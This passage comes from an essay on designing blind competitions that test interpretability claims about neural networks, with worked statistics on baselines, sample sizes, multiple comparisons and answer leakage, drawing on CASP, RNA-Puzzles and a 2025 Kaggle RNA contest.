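Tests against known labels separate trained models from random ones better. *SAEBench* (2025) reports that probes reached 94% accuracy on a trained language model and 84% on one with random weights. The difference is real, but a probe can reach most of that accuracy using only what is in the input. Organisers of a competition should therefore compare real and random features by how well they predict the sealed answers, since being easy to explain is only weak evidence that a feature reflects anything the network has learned. For instance, they could compare Goodfire's 11 measures of DNA fragments with thousands of random sets of 11 on blood samples from new patients.

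Organisers should also choose the random comparison before anyone sees the results. In *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models*, Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026) simulated cells with 128 genes, so they knew which genes controlled which. They trained a network on these cells and compared it with versions that had wholly or partly random weights. The conclusions they drew from attribution depended strongly on the baseline and random comparison they used.

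Experts' forecasts are a strong baseline on some subjects and a weak one on others. In *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024), the pooled forecasts of 119 experts correlated at 0.87 with the effects measured in a study of emotions and gender, and GPT-4's forecasts correlated at 0.89. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) covered 405 recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. Experts were right only about 20% of the time, and language models scored between 14% and 26%.

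The experts in that study knew which of their answers to trust. They were right about 5% of the time when they thought nobody could predict the outcome without doing the experiment, and about 80% of the time when they thought it highly predictable. The models were right about 20% of the time however predictable they judged the outcome to be. (*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, however, reports that models were more often right when they were more confident.) Organisers could have specialists rate beforehand how predictable the answer to each question is. A team that did well on the questions rated least predictable would probably be drawing on something other than common knowledge.

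Comparing the same team's answers with and without access to a network's internals is the most informative test. It is also the hardest to arrange, because people can't forget what they have seen inside a network. A team could seal its answers before looking inside and then revise them, but it would also have had longer to think, as human groups do in the second stage of CASP's test on complexes. With several networks and enough people, organisers could instead choose at random for each question which team members may look inside.

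AI agents would make this easier, because organisers can start a fresh copy that has never seen the weights. They would need several runs with the weights and several without, since an agent's answers vary. When Tu and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra five more times on 29 of their tasks, its scores on the same task had a typical standard deviation of 0.15.

### A paired test on 40 questions

Suppose organisers draw up 40 questions about patients, and a team answers each one both with and without the weights, under rules that keep the two sets of answers separate. These results are invented:

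| | Right without the weights | Wrong without the weights | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right with the weights | 13 | 9 | 22 |
| Wrong with the weights | 4 | 14 | 18 |
| Total | 17 | 23 | 40 |

The team got 22 right with the weights and 17 without, but only the questions on which the two results differ count as evidence, as in the contest between the team and the doctors. There are 13 of these. The team got 9 of them right only with the weights and the other 4 right only without them.

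The sign test, which is the same coin-toss calculation as before, gives the chance of a split at least as uneven as 9 to 4. This time it should count splits in both directions, because a convincing but wrong story about a network could also lead a team astray:

p = 2 × (715 + 286 + 78 + 13 + 1) / 2¹³ ≈ 0.27

A useless tool would produce a difference at least this large, in either direction, about 27% of the time, so the result neither establishes an advantage nor rules one out. The gain was 5 questions in 40, or 12.5 percentage points, with an approximate 95% interval from a loss of 5 points to a gain of 30. With three times as many questions and the same proportions, access would come out ahead on 27 and behind on 12, and the 27% would fall to about 2%. Tu and colleagues had a similar difficulty with 100 public tasks and one run of each. They could separate strong set-ups from weak ones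 but could not rank the six leaders.

The team in this example was already right on 17 of the 40 questions without the weights. A contest that published only the 22 correct answers would credit all of them to the reading of the internals, when at most 9 depended on access to the weights.

Even a clear win would show that access to the internals helped, but not that the team's descriptions of them were faithful. A team can feed a network's internal values into its own statistical model as ready-made measurements and predict well without understanding any of them. Organisers could reward descriptions by having each team write down what it had found and giving that text to people who have never seen the network. The hospital researcher, for example, would have to explain how to measure a winding vein well enough for a stranger to do it. If these readers answered the sealed questions better with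 the text than without it, the text would have to contain useful information about patients.

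## Can enough answers be found and kept hidden?

The team that answered 40 questions with and without a network's weights would have needed about 120 for a clear result. For each question, someone has to measure the answer and keep it private until the entries are in. CASP has been asking laboratories for such answers for three decades and has received about 80 a round, but its organisers now find good ones harder to get.

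The shortage exists partly because CASP concentrates on problems that deep learning hasn't solved, which makes most ordinary protein structures too easy to use. There are fewer structures to request for harder kinds of molecule. Kryshtafovych and colleagues note that the PDB released just 116 RNA-only structures in 2024, the year CASP16 used 42 RNA targets. For CASP16, the organisers tried to collect a larger and more representative set of molecules that switch between several shapes, but only partly succeeded.

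No single laboratory can supply enough targets. The 101 targets in CASP16 came from 56 groups in 15 countries, an average of fewer than two per group, so the organisers depend on small voluntary contributions from many laboratories.

### What contributors gain

A laboratory gives up little when it lets CASP use a structure it was already solving, and in return it gets co-authorship of a paper. *Protein Target Highlights in CASP16* (Alexander, Follonier and colleagues, 2025) has 35 authors, most of them from laboratories that supplied structures.

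Sometimes the predictions also help with the experiment. X-ray measurements of a crystal record how strong the scattered rays are but not their phases (how their waves line up), and a crystallographer needs both to calculate a structure. A good enough prediction can supply approximate phases. According to *RNA target highlights in CASP15*, one laboratory used a submitted model this way.

Contributors also need to trust the organisers, because a leak could let a rival publish first. Miao and Westhof (2026), in *RNA-Puzzles in the AI era*, describe a long-running series of blind tests on RNA and say its confidentiality made it possible for experimenters to take part. CASP can keep a structure confidential even after the assessment, which may matter more to companies. In CASP16, Roche supplied data on 208 complexes of proteins with small molecules, and Idorsia, another drug company, supplied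 20. These were the first such data sets CASP had obtained from drug companies, but they made a fairly easy test because they concerned well-known drug targets with related structures already in the public archive.

Most of these incentives don't apply to a hypothesis that nobody was already testing. A hospital that holds old eye photographs and later kidney diagnoses can check the claim about winding veins with some staff time, and co-authorship of a paper may be enough to persuade it. If the claim needs new photographs and five years of follow-up, no laboratory has a finished result to hold back, but the organisers would have to pay for the measurement, as CACHE does.

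Chen's *How Science Competitions Fuel Biology Breakthroughs* describes organisers who made their own answers. For the Virtual Cell Challenge, which began in June 2025, the Arc Institute silenced genes in human embryonic cells and measured how the cells responded. It released results for 150 genes as training data, used 50 more for a live leaderboard and held back another 100 for the final ranking. Like CACHE, the institute chose its own question and could therefore produce all the answers with one kind of experiment.

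### How many claims a verdict needs

Suppose a team reads claims about disease out of networks, and 30% of comparable claims made without a network turn out to be true. The organisers want a test that a team with no skill, whose claims also succeed 30% of the time, passes only 5% of the time. A team whose claims succeed 50% of the time should pass 80% of the time. If the number of true claims roughly follows a normal distribution, the team must submit

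n = [(1.645 × √(0.3 × 0.7) + 0.842 × √(0.5 × 0.5)) / (0.5 − 0.3)]² ≈ 34.5

or 35 claims. The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 cut off the top 5% and the top 20% of a normal distribution. The square roots are the standard deviations for one claim at the two success rates, and the denominator is the difference the test has to detect. To detect a success rate of 40% instead of 50%, the team would need 136 claims.

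The approximation slightly underestimates the number of claims needed. With 35 claims the pass mark has to be 16, and a team with a 50% success rate reaches it only 75% of the time. An exact calculation gives 39 claims and a pass mark of 17. The skilled team then passes 83% of the time and the unskilled one 5%.

Now suppose 20 teams enter and none has any skill. If their luck is independent, the chance that at least one passes is

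1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

or 64%. The contest would probably announce a successful method although there was none.

The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by the number of entrants, so that each unskilled team has a 0.25% chance of passing. The chance that at least one of the 20 passes falls to about 5%, but each team now needs 73 claims. If every team makes its own claims, the organisers need 1,460 answers, which is more than CASP has ever collected. If all the teams answer the same questions, 73 answers are enough, but the teams can't choose what to claim.

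Repeated rounds can require fewer answers. All 20 teams first take the 35-claim test, which uses 700 answers, and those that pass take it again with new claims. On average, one of 20 unskilled teams passes the first round, so the second needs about 35 more answers, plus 35 for each skilled team that passed. An unskilled team has the same 0.25% chance of passing both rounds. But a skilled team with an 80% chance in each round passes both only 64% of the time, so organisers would miss more good methods.

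Teams must also report every round they enter. A team with no skill that enters ten rounds has a 40% chance of passing at least one, and it could advertise that pass and leave out the other rounds.

These figures assume that claims succeed or fail independently, but five claims about blood vessels in the same patients would not. If 35 claims come in groups of five, with a correlation of 0.25 between claims in the same group, they are equivalent to only 35 / (1 + 4 × 0.25), or 17.5, independent claims.

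### How hidden answers get out

Organisers may collect enough answers and still lose some before the deadline. Early publication forced CASP17 to cancel one target the day after its release. Entrants may also have seen the data, as one group in CASP16 had. RNA-Puzzles doesn't tell predictors which laboratory solved a structure, so they don't know whom to ask. Hiding the source would be harder with hospital records, because many doctors and researchers may have used them before the contest begins.

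AI agents that search the web add another risk, because they may come across the answer while looking for legitimate background. But banning searches would remove much of what the agents do well. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) reports that coding agents predict protein structures reasonably well with access to databases of sequences and structures, but much less accurately without that access. The private tasks in *Science Prediction Universe* avoid the problem because their results weren't online. Miao and Westhof recommend that organisers check for leaks before they release a target and again after the round.

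Organisers can also give answers away through the scores. Suppose an entrant submits 40 yes-or-no answers and learns how many are right. If she changes one answer and resubmits, her total rises if the new answer is right and falls if it is wrong. By repeating this with other answers, she can learn all 40 in 40 submissions, since the total reveals the last one. At two submissions a day, this takes 20 days. An honest entrant can get some of the same benefit unintentionally by keeping whichever version of a program scores best.

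| Remedy | What it helps prevent | Its main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Short prediction window | Someone publishes the answer before the deadline. | People have less time to think. |
| Sealed submissions | Entrants change their claims once they see the data. | An entrant may already know the answer. |
| Limited feedback | Entrants work out the answers from their scores. | Teams learn less from their mistakes. |
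| Code frozen before the answers are public | Entrants use anything published or scored after the deadline. | It suits fixed procedures better than human judgement. |

CASP planned shorter prediction windows for RNA in CASP17 because laboratories can now solve some of these structures quickly. RNA-Puzzles gives servers 48 hours and human experts three to four weeks. A short window does little to protect a test of the claim about kidney disease if the hospital's records have been available to researchers for years. The organisers would do better to use records the hospital has never shared, or diagnoses it has not yet made.

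### The 2025 RNA code competition

*Template-based RNA structure prediction advanced through a blind code competition* (Lee, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that combined several of these remedies. More than 1,700 teams entered through Kaggle, Google's platform for data-science competitions, and submitted programs instead of predicted structures. Kaggle ran each program on its own servers, without internet access, using RNA sequences the teams never saw.

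Each program returned five models of every molecule, and the best of the five counted. The models only had to give the position of one atom per nucleotide, the building block of RNA. Kaggle superposed each model on the measured structure and calculated

score = (1/L) × Σ 1 / (1 + (dᵢ/d₀)²)

where L is the number of nucleotides in the measured structure and dᵢ is how far atom i lies from its measured position. For molecules of at least 30 nucleotides, the distance d₀ is 0.6√(L − 0.5) − 2.5 angstroms, which makes the score less dependent on size. In a molecule of 100 nucleotides, d₀ is about 3.5 angstroms, so an atom that far out earns half as much as a perfectly placed one. A score above 0.45 means that the overall fold is right.

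The training phase ran from 27 February to 29 May 2025. It began with 20 CASP16 targets whose structures were still unreleased, and a public leaderboard showed each team's average score. Teams could submit two programs a day, or roughly 180 in all. They could also read the predictions and papers from CASP16.

After seven weeks the hosts removed the targets whose structures were about to become public and added three from RNA-Puzzles, leaving eight targets. Every team's score then fell below Vfold's. Vfold, a group of human experts who had led the RNA category in CASP16, served as a baseline. The new set was harder, since Vfold and AlphaFold3 also scored lower on it. But some teams had been ahead of Vfold before the change, so weeks of feedback on the old targets may have inflated their earlier scores.

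By the deadline, 11 teams were ahead of Vfold again. The top three scored 0.671, 0.653 and 0.615, against 0.461 for Vfold. The comparison still wasn't fair, because the teams had seen their scores on these targets and, for the CASP16 targets, had worked almost a year later than Vfold.

The final test removed both advantages. Each team chose two of its programs, and the hosts ran them on 20 targets whose sequences and structures became public only after the deadline. Some laboratories may have solved their structures by then, but the teams could no longer change their code. Human experts, who had agreed not to enter the Kaggle contest, also predicted ten of the targets for RNA-Puzzles.

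| Entrant | 10 RNA-Puzzles targets | 10 other targets | All 20 targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vfold (human experts) | 0.507 | – | – |
| john | 0.491 | 0.664 | 0.578 |
| odat | 0.418 | 0.706 | 0.562 |
| Eigen | 0.425 | 0.661 | 0.543 |
| AlphaFold3 | 0.396 | 0.533 | 0.464 |

On the ten shared targets, the programs' large lead over Vfold disappeared. Most of the differences between Vfold and the three best programs were not statistically significant, though Lee and colleagues acknowledge that ten targets may be too few to detect a difference. All three programs did significantly better than AlphaFold3 on the full set, but this evidence is weaker after accounting for the number of comparisons.

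The ranking was more stable than the scores. The three teams that led the public leaderboard at the deadline also took the top three places in the final test. If the final order of just the 11 leading teams had been random, the chance of this would have been 1 in 165. The contest worked like the two-round test described above, since a team that was lucky on the public targets had to succeed again on new ones.

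A hidden answer may still closely resemble a published one. For 19 of the 20 final targets, the PDB already held a structure similar enough to serve as a template. The hosts had included three targets with almost identical relatives to check that the programs could find those relatives. The two best teams did well largely by searching for such templates, which the rules allowed, so the results are weak evidence of how well teams can predict the structure of RNA with no known relatives. A claim about kidney disease might likewise be true, unpublished and still easy to guess from a paper on a related disease. Miao and Westhof want organisers to score predictions separately according to whether a network could have learned the structure from earlier data.

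After the contest, one entrant used an automated search to combine several programs, guided by scores on the final 20 targets. The combination scored about 0.63, above the winner's 0.578, but those targets were no longer a blind test of it. Lee and colleagues built a new network, RNAPro, which scored about 0.64 on the same targets. They say it needs a new blind test.

A team with a fixed way of reading networks could enter such a contest by submitting its program. The organisers would later run the program on a network trained on a disease the team had not studied, then test the resulting claims on unreleased patient data. Any language model inside the program would also be frozen and offline, so it couldn't find results published after the deadline. If a researcher instead picks out features by experience, the organisers can't freeze her judgement, but they can freeze her claim and the program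 that measures the veins.

### Who pays for the judge

CASP needs money even though laboratories give it structures for free. *Updates to the CASP Infrastructure in 2024* describes a centre at the University of California, Davis, that runs the systems and handles all the data. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) supported it for years. NIH's grant record, *Center for Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP)*, lists an award of $638,990 for the 2024 fiscal year. Bigler notes on the website of the National Institute of General Medical Sciences that the grant came from that institute.

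If the other year of the two-year cycle cost the same, the grant came to about $1.3 million per round, or less than $13,000 for each of CASP16's targets. The cost is low because it excludes the experiments, which a contest that had to commission its own answers would also have to pay for.

The grant's project period ended on 31 May 2025, between CASP16 and CASP17. That year, journalists learned that Google DeepMind would fund CASP as CASP's NIH money ran out. CASP17 went ahead in 2026, and CASP's website still listed NIGMS as the sponsor. The website doesn't show how much each funder paid.

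DeepMind is an awkward funder because it won CASP13 and CASP14 with AlphaFold, and its parent company still has a commercial interest in predicting structures. Understanding AI reports that DeepMind limited access to AlphaFold3 partly because Alphabet wanted to pursue drug discovery through a subsidiary, Isomorphic Labs. A good result in CASP could help sell such work.

CASP's outside targets and independent assessors leave a funder little room to change a score, and anyone can repeat the calculations on the published models. A funder could have more influence before the round, when the organisers choose categories and invite assessors, or afterwards, when they need money for the next one. CASP17 uses AlphaFold3 to judge which targets are hard. This probably lowers AlphaFold3's own scores, because it favours targets on which the network fails, but it also makes one company's product the standard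 of difficulty. None of this is evidence that DeepMind influenced a result.

DeepMind's position has changed since the gift. Engadget's *Google DeepMind disbands its Nobel-prize winning AlphaFold team* reports that some staff moved to Isomorphic Labs and others to work on Google's Gemini models. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, announced in June 2026 that he was leaving for Anthropic. During CASP17, CASP's website listed him as a DeepMind member of its scientific advisory board. DeepMind may now have less reason to compete in CASP, but Alphabet still has reason to care about the results.

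The RNA code competition had similar overlaps. Lee and colleagues include employees of Kaggle and the chip maker NVIDIA, as well as members of the winning teams. Google owned Kaggle, which hosted the competition, and Google's AlphaFold3 was one of the baselines. But a public program calculated the scores, so the hosts had less discretion than CASP's assessors have.

A contest on claims read out of networks would probably face the same conflict, because companies that build networks or sell tools for examining them have a reason to pay for it. The organisers could ask several rivals to share the cost, as drug companies do when they fund OpenFold, an open alternative to AlphaFold. The organisers could also collect the money before the round starts, publish the terms, and give funders no say in the choice of questions or assessors.
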